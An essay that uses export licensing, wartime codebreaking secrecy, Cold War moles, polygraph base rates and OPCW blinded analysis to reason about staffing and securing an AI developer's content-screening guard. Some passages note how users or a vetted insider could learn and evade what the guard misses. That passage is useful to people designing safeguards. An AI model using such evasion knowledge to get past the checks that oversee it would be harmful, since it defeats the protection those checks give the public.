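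The delays were continuing in August 2026. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association, found that 66% of companies had licences pending for at least three months and 31% had some pending for one to two years. The council's members want faster approvals, so its figures probably describe the worst-affected trade.

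The bureau received a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement. In April two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) to speed up decisions. The bureau's work is still growing. In November 2026 it added controls on advanced computing that also cover some remote use of foreign data centres, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

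### Delay, approve or refuse

An overloaded expert office can let cases wait, approve them without much checking or refuse them. The rules make waiting the easiest option. If another department misses its 30-day deadline, the bureau may go ahead as though that department had agreed. If the bureau misses the 90-day deadline, the exporter does not get a licence by default, and Clinton's order gives nobody a right to sue. To refuse a licence, the bureau must give its reasons and a legal basis and let the company reply, but it need do none of this to leave an application unanswered.

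Fear of mistakes has the same effect. In WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), an NPR story, one current and two former employees say Kessler was so worried about a wrong decision that he screened every application himself. The bureau handles more than a hundred a day, so spending three minutes on each would take him more than five hours. Bloomberg's sources said the system let him block any licence and that his predecessors rarely looked at individual cases. The person familiar with the bureau denied that the closer control had caused a backlog, and the White House said it had ended careless approvals.

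The bureau makes the same accusation against its previous leaders. It says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, and that the bureau granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The 2,100 licences do not prove that reviewers were careless, since ministers or officials may choose to allow less sensitive sales to a listed company. But the same number of staff handling 53% more applications would have had less time for each, and the Consarc case shows what a hurried or narrow answer can miss.

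Officials have also used delay after losing an argument over policy. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Study*, Dennis Kloske, a senior Commerce official, testified that he tried to tie up some sales to Iraq "in red tape" after his warnings early in 1990 failed to persuade top administration officials. His delays may have kept useful equipment from Iraq, but an exporter waiting for an answer could not have told them from ordinary slowness.

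An AI guard has less room for delay than an export licensing office, because users expect answers within seconds. If the guard or its human reviewers cannot keep up, the developer must either let messages through or refuse them, and it should decide which in advance. Biologists and security researchers who apply for access to hazardous knowledge can wait weeks while the developer vets them. The few experts able to judge these applicants are probably also the ones reviewing the guard's hardest cases.

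## Pearl Harbor and 11 September: warnings kept from people who needed them

An "is informed" letter lets an exporter act on intelligence without seeing it. Allied armies needed something similar during the Second World War, when British and American codebreakers were reading enemy radio messages. The enemy could have stopped them by changing its ciphers, so the two countries had to decide which commanders could read the decrypted messages and how to use them without revealing that the ciphers had been broken.

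### Ultra and the special liaison units

The British called intelligence from the enemy's best ciphers *Ultra*. Most of it came from Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre north of London. In June 1943 the US War Department agreed with the British that field commanders would receive Ultra through special channels (War Department, 1943). Small teams, which the British called special liaison units, were attached to each headquarters. They decrypted incoming messages using their own ciphers and delivered them only to people on an approved list.

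The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which covered the Pacific and Asia, set a standard list of six recipients at an army headquarters: the commander, the chief of staff, their deputies, and the senior intelligence and operations officers. Adding anyone else usually meant applying to Washington or London with reasons. Smaller formations normally received orders based on Ultra but not the messages themselves. Recipients signed a form, lost access when they changed jobs, and were preferably not sent afterwards to posts where the enemy might capture them.

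Recipients were allowed to act on Ultra only if the enemy could explain the action in some other way. If a decrypt revealed a target, the commander had to send a reconnaissance patrol or arrange some other cover before attacking. Orders to units without access to Ultra could not include the exact time or place of an enemy operation known only from Ultra.

A US Army review of Ultra in Europe, now in the NSA's records, gives two examples. One morning a decrypt placed a large number of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The Americans sent a pilot to look, and after he reported the vehicles, fighter-bombers attacked. By evening the Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 400. In March 1945 they learned that two factories made all the medium howitzer shells for the German armies in the west. They destroyed both and bombed similar targets nearby as cover.

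Ultra also helped people who were not allowed to read it. About 28 American officers briefed its recipients and corrected mistakes in ordinary intelligence reports. In Normandy, a captured pilot said he had flown from "Essay". An air unit knew of no such airfield and proposed bombing Lessay. The Ultra officer knew from decrypts that German fighters were using Essay and that Lessay was ploughed up, so he advised the unit to wait, without revealing his source. Photographs then showed Essay and two other airstrips, and aircraft attacked all three the next day.

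These officers found it hardest to stop commanders from using Ultra without cover. A commander answered for the battle in front of him, but exposing the source would hurt every other commander too. Daily reminders did not entirely solve the problem. Some colleagues also resented the officers' unexplained work, which made that work harder.

### Magic and its short list

The Americans had broken Purple, the cipher machine that Japan used for its most secret diplomatic messages. They called intelligence from this and other Japanese diplomatic ciphers *Magic*. *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, an NSA history (Parker, 1994), lists three cabinet secretaries, six senior officers and the president's naval aide as the recipients of Magic in Washington in 1941. Two officers chose which translations policymakers would see each day.

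The list left out some people whose work depended on the messages. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, summarises that year's congressional inquiry. The FBI was responsible for catching Japanese spies, but nobody told it about a February 1941 message in which Tokyo listed the information it wanted from the United States. The head of the Army's intelligence branch never had access to Magic, although one of his subordinates delivered it to others. Nobody kept a reliable record of who had seen which message.

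William Friedman, who led the Army team that broke Purple, explains this secrecy in *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* Officials assumed there were spies among the thousands of Japanese nationals on Oahu, so Washington feared that sending Magic to Hawaii would eventually reveal to Japan that its cipher had been broken. Friedman thought American ciphers could have carried the messages safely.

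The wider fear of exposure was well founded. In 1944 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote to the Republican presidential candidate, Thomas Dewey, to stop him from using the secret in his campaign. He described how American agents had secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan then changed its military attachés' code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one. Witnesses at the inquiry believed that Magic had greatly shortened the war and saved many thousands of lives, according to the inquiry's summary, which a speaker at the Army Security Agency, the Army's codebreaking service, later quoted.

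Staff shortages were a separate problem. Friedman recalls that a few dozen people in Washington were trying to keep up with Japanese messages from around the world. Only a handful could translate them, and there was no pool of trained and trustworthy translators to recruit from. Several important messages, including an inquiry about the fleet's defences at Pearl Harbor, were still unprocessed when Japan attacked on 7 December 1941.

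### What the Hawaii commanders knew

Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet from Pearl Harbor, and General Walter Short commanded the Army forces meant to protect the fleet. The Army never sent Short any Magic, and the Navy stopped sending it to Kimmel after July 1941. *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a Navy inquiry, found that Kimmel relied mainly on messages from Washington to follow relations with Japan. Washington warned its Pacific commanders in late November, but named the Philippines among the likely targets.

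Most of the table below comes from the Central Intelligence Group's study. The entry on Short and the missing carriers comes from the *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Defense Department review.

| Information before the attack | Kimmel | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's requests for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor | No | No |
| Washington's warning of 27 November | Yes | Yes |
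| Japanese diplomats destroying their codes, a sign of war | Yes, on four occasions | Not from Kimmel; his staff heard, but witnesses disagreed on whether he did |
| Radio listeners had lost track of four Japanese carriers | Yes | No |
| A suspicious telephone call from Honolulu to Japan about aircraft, searchlights and ships | No | Yes, the evening before |

Like Washington, the two commanders had kept information from their subordinates. Short was told to limit the 27 November warning to the "minimum essential officers", and he interpreted this too narrowly. Kimmel did not make sure that the admiral in charge of patrol planes knew of the warning, and another admiral took ships to sea without having heard any of the warnings. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the Army's radar, guns and fighters were on alert.

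Kimmel and Short both said Magic would have led them to prepare properly. The congressional committee agreed they should have had the relevant parts, but doubted it would have made much difference, given how they used the information they had. It held them directly responsible for failing to meet the attack, though it also blamed the War and Navy departments, as an NSA history notes. It concluded that secrecy should not prevent an organisation from doing its work, and that paraphrasing could have protected the source.

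The committee also thought that Washington should have explained what the intelligence meant. Kimmel knew that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, which nearly all the expert witnesses took to mean war. Washington had assumed he would consider this vital, but he did not.

### Lost in the noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study *Pearl Harbor* gave a different explanation. Security requirements did keep some of the signs from people who needed them, but other signs were lost among the many more that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. If the second problem was the main one, sending Kimmel all of Magic would have given him the same confusing mass of signs that Washington already had.

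Officials in Washington did read Magic, but none of them predicted the attack. Parker notes that the diplomatic messages contained nothing about the movements of the Japanese fleet. That information was in naval messages the Americans could not yet read.

The Philippines had a Purple machine, but Japanese bombers caught General Douglas MacArthur's aircraft on the ground hours after he learned of Pearl Harbor. Admiral Thomas Hart's fleet, also based in the Philippines, lost only two flying boats there and a gunboat at Shanghai on the first day. Parker credits much of the fleet's success to radio intelligence, but says that little of that intelligence came from breaking codes. Access to Magic does not explain why one commander did so much better than the other.

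MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, disagreed. He said in 1945 that any competent intelligence officer who saw the messages from mid-November onward would have known immediately that Pearl Harbor was a target. He had the benefit of hindsight and was arguing against the Navy's near-monopoly on codebreaking.

The requests for ship positions are better evidence against Wohlstetter, because they suggest that a message can be noise to people watching the whole world and still matter to someone guarding one place. In a message of 15 November, which Washington translated on 3 December, Tokyo asked for reports on the ships in Pearl Harbor at least twice a week. To officials in Washington this looked like routine spying, since Japanese diplomats were also reporting on Panama, Manila and the American west coast. Kimmel, who was responsible for that harbour, might have taken it more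 seriously.

### Need to share, and two leaks

The 9/11 Commission found that information had been similarly scattered before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda suspect, had a US visa and that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not get either man onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI agent investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing then asked to join the search for Mihdhar, but a colleague told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal work did not allow it. The Commission concluded that the colleague had probably misunderstood the rules. Both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

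The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report criticised a "need-to-know" culture and called for a "need-to-share" one. It noted that officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The Commission proposed that agencies first write each report in a form that many people could read, then let readers request more detail and keep a record of who asked. It also blamed a failure of imagination, and said it could not know whether any single step would have stopped the plot.

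Agencies did share more, and the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on SIPRNet, the Secret-level network where the Department of Energy does not allow its bomb designs. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. Her work was on Iraq, but she could copy cables from embassies worldwide.

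The State Department then took its cables off SIPRNet, and the Defense Department restricted the copying of files to discs and portable drives. In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect employees who misused their access. These measures did not stop Edward Snowden, a systems administrator working for the NSA as a contractor, from giving journalists a large collection of its documents in 2013. Administrators need wide access to keep a network running, even if they have no reason to read what is on it. The NSA's director then announced plans to cut the number of administrators by about 90%. The Pearl Harbor inquiry had already noted that Washington trusted clerks and technicians with Magic while denying it to senior officials.

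### What each extra reader adds

Suppose each reader of a warning has a one in five chance of understanding it and a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. With ten readers, the chance that at least one understands it is 89%, and the chance of a leak is 0.1%. With twenty, the chance that at least one understands it rises to 99%. Adding more readers barely increases that chance, but the chance of a leak reaches about 10% with 1,000 readers, and a leak is nearly certain with 100,000.

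Real readers do not judge independently of one another, which matters most for whether anyone understands the warning. The officials in Washington shared much the same expectations, so adding another official like them would have helped little, while adding Kimmel would have helped more. The damage from a leak also depends on how much material each reader can take. Ultra's liaison officers at field headquarters collected and destroyed the messages after use, so a disloyal recipient would have had little on paper to steal, whereas Manning had access to a whole database.

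### The field commanders for an AI guard

A developer's human reviewers are like the officials in Washington, because they see alerts from everywhere. The equivalent of a field commander is someone outside that group who can act on a particular danger. That might be another AI developer, because a person whose account one company closes will probably try another. It could also be the police, or a business that runs its own service on the generator and knows its customers. If the danger is in an innocent user's own workshop, that user may be the right person to warn.

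These people don't usually need the flagged conversation, which may contain hazardous details and show what the guard can detect. Another developer may need only a description of the account and its behaviour, while the police need to know who is involved, what the person seems to be planning and how sure the reviewers are. Kimmel didn't see what the code-burning meant, which is a good reason to include the reviewers' judgement.

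Ultra came from an enemy's messages, whereas most customers whose conversations a guard reads mean no harm. If every alert went to the police, false alarms would bury the serious cases, and officials would receive innocent people's private conversations that they had no reason to read. Reviewers therefore have to choose what to pass on, and can make the same mistake as the officers who saw nothing special in Tokyo's interest in Pearl Harbor. A developer could reduce that risk by including reviewers with different backgrounds and letting outside recipients say what they are worried about.

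Acting on an alert can also reveal how the guard works. If an account closes seconds after a message, its owner can guess what caused it. Closing accounts in weekly batches would hide the cause, much as bombing nearby targets hid the interest in two factories, but it would also give a dangerous user several more days of access. Developers can probably accept more exposure than the wartime codebreakers could, because people already know that guards exist and a developer can retrain one that users have learned to evade.

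## Philby, Ames and Hanssen: spies inside the offices that hunted spies

An outsider who wants to know what a detector can catch may find it easier to recruit someone who runs it than to probe it with test messages. Counterintelligence officers, who look for foreign spies and protect their own side's agents, make especially valuable recruits. They know whom their service suspects and who is informing for it, so a traitor among them can get rid of the people most likely to expose him. Soviet intelligence had such a recruit in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in the 1940s, and later had one in the CIA and another in the FBI.

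| | Kim Philby | Aldrich Ames | Robert Hanssen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Head of MI6's anti-Soviet section from 1944 | Head of the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations from 1983 | Mostly Soviet counterintelligence at the FBI |
| What he could see | British work against Soviet intelligence, and later some CIA and FBI secrets | CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide | FBI sources, joint projects with other agencies and, later, the hunt for himself |
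| How long he lasted | Recruited in 1934, an MI6 officer from 1940 to 1951, fled in 1963 | Almost nine years, 1985 to 1994 | Three periods between 1979 and 2001 |
| What exposed him | Friends who fled, then an old acquaintance's evidence | Bank deposits that matched his meetings with a Soviet diplomat | Information that the FBI obtained in late 2000 |

### Philby and the man from Istanbul

In the late summer of 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Istanbul, offered to defect to Britain. He would name Soviet agents in London in return for money and safe passage, including one who he said was acting as head of a section of British counter-espionage. The description fitted Philby, and the offer went to him because his section dealt with Soviet matters. He warned his Soviet contact, arranged to go to Istanbul himself and took a long time to get there. By the time he arrived,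 Soviet officials had flown Volkov to Moscow.

Sending every report of a Soviet spy to one expert desk is efficient and keeps the secret among few people. In this case it let the accused man decide what happened to his accuser.

Philby moved to Washington in 1949 as MI6's link with the CIA and FBI. There he learned that codebreakers were close to identifying Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, as a Soviet agent. Maclean fled in May 1951 with Guy Burgess, who had been lodging in Philby's house, and MI6 had to let Philby go. Investigators suspected him but had no proof they could use in court, and in 1955 the foreign secretary cleared him in Parliament. In 1962 an old friend told the authorities that Philby had tried to recruit her before the war. An MI6 colleague confronted him in Beirut the following January, and he escaped to the Soviet Union within days.

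### Ames at the CIA

Ames's branch judged whether the CIA's Soviet agents were genuine and whether the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, had discovered any of them. To do this, he had to see nearly every case. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) found that his supervisors in Mexico City knew about his heavy drinking and poor work, but his new supervisors did not.

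In April 1985, worried about debts after separating from his wife, Ames left a note at the Soviet embassy asking for $50,000. In exchange he described two or three cases that the CIA already believed the KGB controlled, so he thought he was selling almost nothing. In June he handed over five to seven pounds of messages that identified more than ten important CIA and FBI sources. He later admitted that he did this partly to remove the people in the KGB best placed to tell the CIA about him. The Soviet Union executed ten of the agents the CIA lost.

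By the end of 1985 the CIA realised that something had gone badly wrong, and cut the number of people who could see new cases. In October 1986 it set up a team of four to find the cause, kept small so that a traitor would not hear of it. Managers chose people who knew the agency's operations, but did not ask for anyone with training in investigation or finance. The KGB meanwhile spread false explanations, such as careless work by CIA officers, and the team spent years checking them.

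In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means, knowing that his wife did not come from a rich family. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When he returned, the agency assigned him other leads. In 1990 the CIA's own Counterintelligence Center took Ames on because it needed an officer with his background, although its managers knew of the suspicions. The job gave him access to data on almost every double agent the United States controlled.

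Two FBI agents joined the search in 1991. The joint team listed 198 CIA employees who had access to the lost cases and picked out 29 for closer attention, including Ames. In 1992 bank records showed large deposits soon after his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

### Hanssen at the FBI

Hanssen began spying in November 1979, months after joining a counterintelligence squad in New York. Before that, while working on ordinary criminal cases, he had spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet spies. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances, and reinvestigated his background once in 25 years.

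In October 1985 Hanssen gave the KGB the names of two of its officers who were secretly working for the FBI. Ames had already named both in June. When the FBI learned of the officers' arrests, it formed a team to find the leak, but the bureau had kept such poor records of its documents that the team could not work out who had seen the two cases. The CIA, for all its failures, could draw up its list of 198 people with access to its compromised cases. The FBI team reported in 1987 that it had no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau.

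After Ames's arrest, the FBI searched for another spy and settled on an innocent CIA officer. It never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own staff. In 1999 Hanssen came across files from the search in the FBI's computer system, where staff had put them by mistake. He resumed spying, partly for money and partly, he said, to warn the KGB and save the officer.

The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000. According to press accounts, a former Russian intelligence officer sold the bureau the KGB's file on him. The bureau offered Hanssen a computer security post at headquarters, where it could watch him, and arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

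### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

A vetted group must also consider that a member might use the hazard rather than sell the secret. In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to three media offices and two senators. The letters caused 22 cases and five deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011). Few laboratories worked with such material, so investigators turned to the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines there, was one of the scientists who helped them.

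The FBI later concluded that the spores had come from a flask Ivins was responsible for. He died by suicide in July 2008, as the FBI was preparing charges, and no court ever tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, naming him as the sole culprit, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

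The council's scientists agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax (unrelated to the spy), but said that science alone could not establish where the spores came from (National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). According to the Associated Press (2011), the panel found the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". Even a certain match to the flask would not have identified a person, because other staff also had access to its spores.

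Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, investigators in a small field may have to take advice and samples from people who later become suspects. Bringing in outsiders would avoid this, but they would have to learn much of what made the group dangerous.

### Ten spies among 10,000 staff

A polygraph records bodily signs such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Agencies use it to screen staff they have no reason to suspect. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) illustrates the difficulty of such screening with an imaginary agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. An examiner can set the test to fail people readily or only when they react strongly.

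| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails people readily | 8 | 2 | About 1,592 | 1 in 200 |
| Fails few people | 2 | 8 | About 40 | About 1 in 21 |

The first setting has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 16%, since 1,592 of the 9,990 innocent employees fail. A test with these rates sounds useful. But the *base rate*, the share of spies among the people tested, is only one in 1,000. Sixteen per cent of a very large group is many more people than 80% of a tiny one:

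share of failures who are spies = (spies × detection rate) ÷ (spies × detection rate + innocent people × false-positive rate)

With these figures, 8 of the 1,600 people who fail are spies, or 0.5%. To raise that share to half while still catching eight spies, the test could fail only eight innocent people. The false-positive rate would have to drop to 0.08%, about 1/200 of its current value. Retesting everyone who failed would help less than it seems, because someone who was nervous the first time will probably be nervous again.

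A failure on the same test is more likely to identify the traitor if the agency first narrows the group. Suppose it gave the sensitive version to the 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases, knowing that one was a traitor. About 31 innocent people would fail, and the traitor would have a four in five chance of failing, so roughly one failure in 40 would be the traitor's. Among the 29 people on the shorter list, it would be about one in seven. This fits the view in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) that polygraphs do well above chance, though far from perfectly, when investigators ask about a specific known event, but are too inaccurate for screening staff.

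A spy who passes a polygraph also comes under less suspicion. On the committee's figures, passing the sensitive test should cut the odds that someone is a spy to about a quarter of what they were, which still leaves a strong suspect under suspicion. In 1986 Ames reacted to a question about approaches from foreign services, but his explanation satisfied the examiner. In April 1991 he reacted to one about foreign contacts, then passed when he was retested four days later. The KGB had advised him to "just relax". The second pass was one reason CIA investigators put their inquiry on hold that autumn. The joint team planned to test everyone on its list who had not taken a polygraph since 1985, which would have left Ames out.

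The best argument for screening is deterrence, which depends on what staff expect, not on the test's accuracy. Ames said he might not have started spying had he known that he would face a polygraph a year later, and Hanssen said he would never have done it if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Both men had reason to blame their employers, but an unexpected test could plausibly frighten a beginner. Screening can also do harm even when it catches someone. In 1983 a polygraph led Edward Lee Howard, a CIA trainee bound for Moscow, to make damaging admissions. The agency dismissed him abruptly, and out of resentment he told the KGB what he knew about the CIA's Soviet operations.

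When polygraph screening flags many loyal people, managers must either hold back their careers or pay to investigate everyone flagged, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). FBI leaders rejected random polygraph tests after Ames's arrest, largely because of false positives, but adopted them after Hanssen's. The Department of Energy, by contrast, stopped polygraph screening in 2006 unless it had a specific cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports.

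### Background checks, money and behaviour

Ames's 1991 background investigation was thorough. One colleague said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, and others said Ames spent far more than his salary. The security officer who read the results saw no counterintelligence concern in them. The results reached the officer's office on the same day as Ames's first polygraph session, so the examiner had not seen them. Hanssen's only reinvestigation, in 1996, relied mainly on references he had chosen, and nobody interviewed him.

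Hanssen said that only a complete investigation of his finances could have exposed him. Fox News' *U.S. Security Study* quotes this statement from *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, 2002), the report of a commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA. Hanssen had put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

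A financial form alone might not have caught either man, because both had cover stories. Ames had a notarised letter saying his house was a gift from his mother-in-law, and a CIA officer's inquiries in Colombia seemed to support it. Investigators had already spent a year on another employee with unexplained money, which turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. The evidence against Ames became strong only when they matched the dates of his deposits with those of his meetings.

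The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program checks the conduct and health, as well as the loyalty, of people with access to nuclear weapons or large amounts of bomb material. They must be recertified every year, based on reviews by a supervisor, a doctor, a manager and security staff, and they face random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor with a concern can take someone off the work immediately.

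Such a scheme would probably have removed Ames, since a supervisor in Rome recalled him being drunk about three times a week. It would also have made supervisors record such behavior, which Ames's supervisors never did. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and others who had read Ivins's medical records concluded, with the benefit of hindsight, that his history should have kept him from getting a clearance. Hanssen would have been a much harder case, because he didn't drink heavily, take drugs or gamble, and he went to Mass every day.

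### Access logs, second persons and split secrets

Some defences don't depend on judging character. The FBI's case system recorded who searched for what, but nobody reviewed the records unless there was already an allegation. Hanssen repeatedly searched it for his own name and address and for the places where he left packages for the Russians. The inspectors thought an audit would have flagged him for investigation. Few loyal employees make such searches repeatedly, so checking for this pattern avoids much of the base-rate problem.

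Access logs are less useful when too many people have a legitimate reason to open a file. The Webster commission found about 500 sensitive cases that the FBI had not properly restricted (Los Angeles Times, *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*). After 11 September 2001 the FBI loosened its restrictions further because they seemed to slow the investigation, and it hardly consulted its security branch (Route Fifty, *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds*, 2002). The DOJ Office of the Inspector General followed up on its 21 recommendations in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). The FBI had created a unit to look for spies among its staff but had not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by staff (Fox News, *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*).

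Under a *two-person rule*, nobody may do a dangerous task or enter a sensitive place alone. Both people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If one employee in 1,000 is a traitor, two employees paired at random will both be traitors about once in a million pairings. The rule protects well against sabotage or theft of a physical object, but poorly against an officer who remembers what he reads. It also needs twice as many qualified people, which a small group may not have.

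*Split knowledge* divides a secret so that no one person holds all of it. A good way to split a safe combination is to give one person a random number and another the difference between that number and the combination, subtracting digit by digit without borrowing. For the combination 52, the first might hold 87 and the second 75. Adding each pair of digits and dropping the tens gives 52. Neither person learns anything from their own number, because every combination remains equally likely. Cutting the combination in half is less secure, since each holder of half a six-digit combination has only 1,000 possibilities left to try instead of a million.

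A weapons designer's understanding cannot be split among several people, and neither could Ames's view of the CIA's Soviet cases, because his job was to compare them. An AI developer can split more. It can encrypt a guard's hazardous training examples so that two people must approve each use, and let engineers run the training without reading the text. But the few experts who write and check the examples still have to read them. One of them could tell an outsider which requests the guard misses without stealing any files, including the trained model. The developer's best protection against this is probably to have a second expert review samples of the first one's decisions, and to rotate the pairs.

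### Eight months for a clearance

Replacing a vetted group member takes time, even when a good candidate is ready. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported that in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 contractor staff waited 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one. An undated ClearanceJobs report, apparently from later in the year, gives 243 and 197 days.

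| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Officials therefore spent more time deciding than investigating. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives much shorter times of 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret by the end of the second quarter, the fastest in over a decade. Those figures cover only the investigation. Like the 227 and 156 days, they leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

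All these numbers may be inaccurate. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruiter's blog post, shows that officials changed one quarter's government-wide average for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it. *What DCSA Actually Does*, from the same site, reports that GAO found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate. It also gives official goals of 40 days for moderate-risk positions and 75 for high-risk ones. Even with large errors, the waits are well above the goals.

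If a group of ten loses two people a year and each replacement takes 243 days to clear, an average of 1.3 posts will be empty, before counting the time to find candidates, get them into a compartment and train them. Managers can avoid the wait by hiring people who already hold clearances, but they have to compete for a limited pool. Managers may also keep or accept someone they have doubts about, as the Counterintelligence Center did with Ames.

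AI developers need government clearances only for staff who will handle official secrets. For hazards that don't involve such secrets, including most biological ones, they can hire a specialist in weeks. But they have to do their own checks on that person, without the legal powers that let the CIA obtain Ames's records from banks and credit card companies.

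## Chemical inspectors, warhead checks and DNA-order screening: detectors that answer only yes or no

An expert who reads secret material can remember it, sell it or misuse it. Some inspection systems lower this risk by having a machine read the material and show people only a yes-or-no result. The operator can then act on the result without knowing the reasons for it, as an exporter does after receiving an "is informed" letter. Inspectors use such machines at chemical plants, physicists have designed them for checking nuclear warheads, and some DNA synthesis companies use them to screen orders.

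### Blinded analysis at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons in nearly every country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that members comply. An annex to the convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Many of the plants that inspectors visit make ordinary commercial products, and the owners do not want them to learn the recipes.

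Inspectors analyse samples on site with a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the sample through a long, thin tube, and different compounds come out at different times. The spectrometer breaks each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. Software then compares the resulting pattern, called a mass spectrum, with a library of known spectra to identify the compound.

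According to OPCW guidance on sampling, inspectors can use general commercial libraries for this step unless they run the instrument in "restricted" mode. In that mode, often called blinded analysis, the software compares the sample only with the OPCW's own database and shows only the matches. If a sample from a pesticide plant contains nothing in the database, the inspectors learn that and nothing else about the recipe. The inspectors also don't need to know what a nerve agent's spectrum looks like.

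The database holds the knowledge used to recognize chemicals, and the OPCW adds to it slowly. The Validation Group, a panel of specialists, examines each new spectrum. The rules in OPCW (2024) require its evaluators to reach a consensus and to pass on only spectra with one of two approving grades. The group sends those to the director-general, who asks the Executive Council, a committee of member states, to approve them. In autumn 2019 the group set its next meeting for the end of March 2020 and asked for new data at least six weeks in advance, according to OPCW (2019). This care makes sense because a faulty entry could lead inspectors to accuse an innocent company and its government, but the database will always lag behind what chemists know.

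### Salisbury and the limits of a list

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the attack was illegal, but the convention's schedules did not include the Novichoks.

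The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* reports that Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1 that October, and that Russia made a rival proposal in November. The members adopted additions in November 2019, twenty months after the attack. Listing a chemical does not settle who used it, and UNIDIR (2022), a United Nations research institute, asks whether the change solved the underlying dispute over compliance or only hid it for a time.

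The OPCW can add unscheduled chemicals to its database, so the database could have included some chemicals before they were scheduled. An undated OPCW presentation describes a database of more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals and mentions that scientific advisers wanted data on relevant unscheduled ones. The *Report of the Forty-Seventh Meeting of the Validation Group* (OPCW, 2018) records that the group put forward data on both kinds in September 2018, six months after the Salisbury attack. OPCW (2025) describes version 28 of the database that inspectors take on site, which includes the chemicals "recently added" to the schedules in 2019 and unscheduled ones that the council approved in July 2025. This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the database did not yet contain the Salisbury agent in March 2018.

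If so, a blinded instrument would have found no match in a sample of a poison that had just put three people in hospital. The OPCW did not depend on one, because its team collected environmental and medical samples and sent them to four OPCW-approved laboratories, which confirmed Britain's identification (OPCW). Chemists in a full laboratory can use the whole spectrum to identify an unlisted compound. Blinded analysis therefore needs the backing of an open laboratory whose staff know a good deal about nerve agents.

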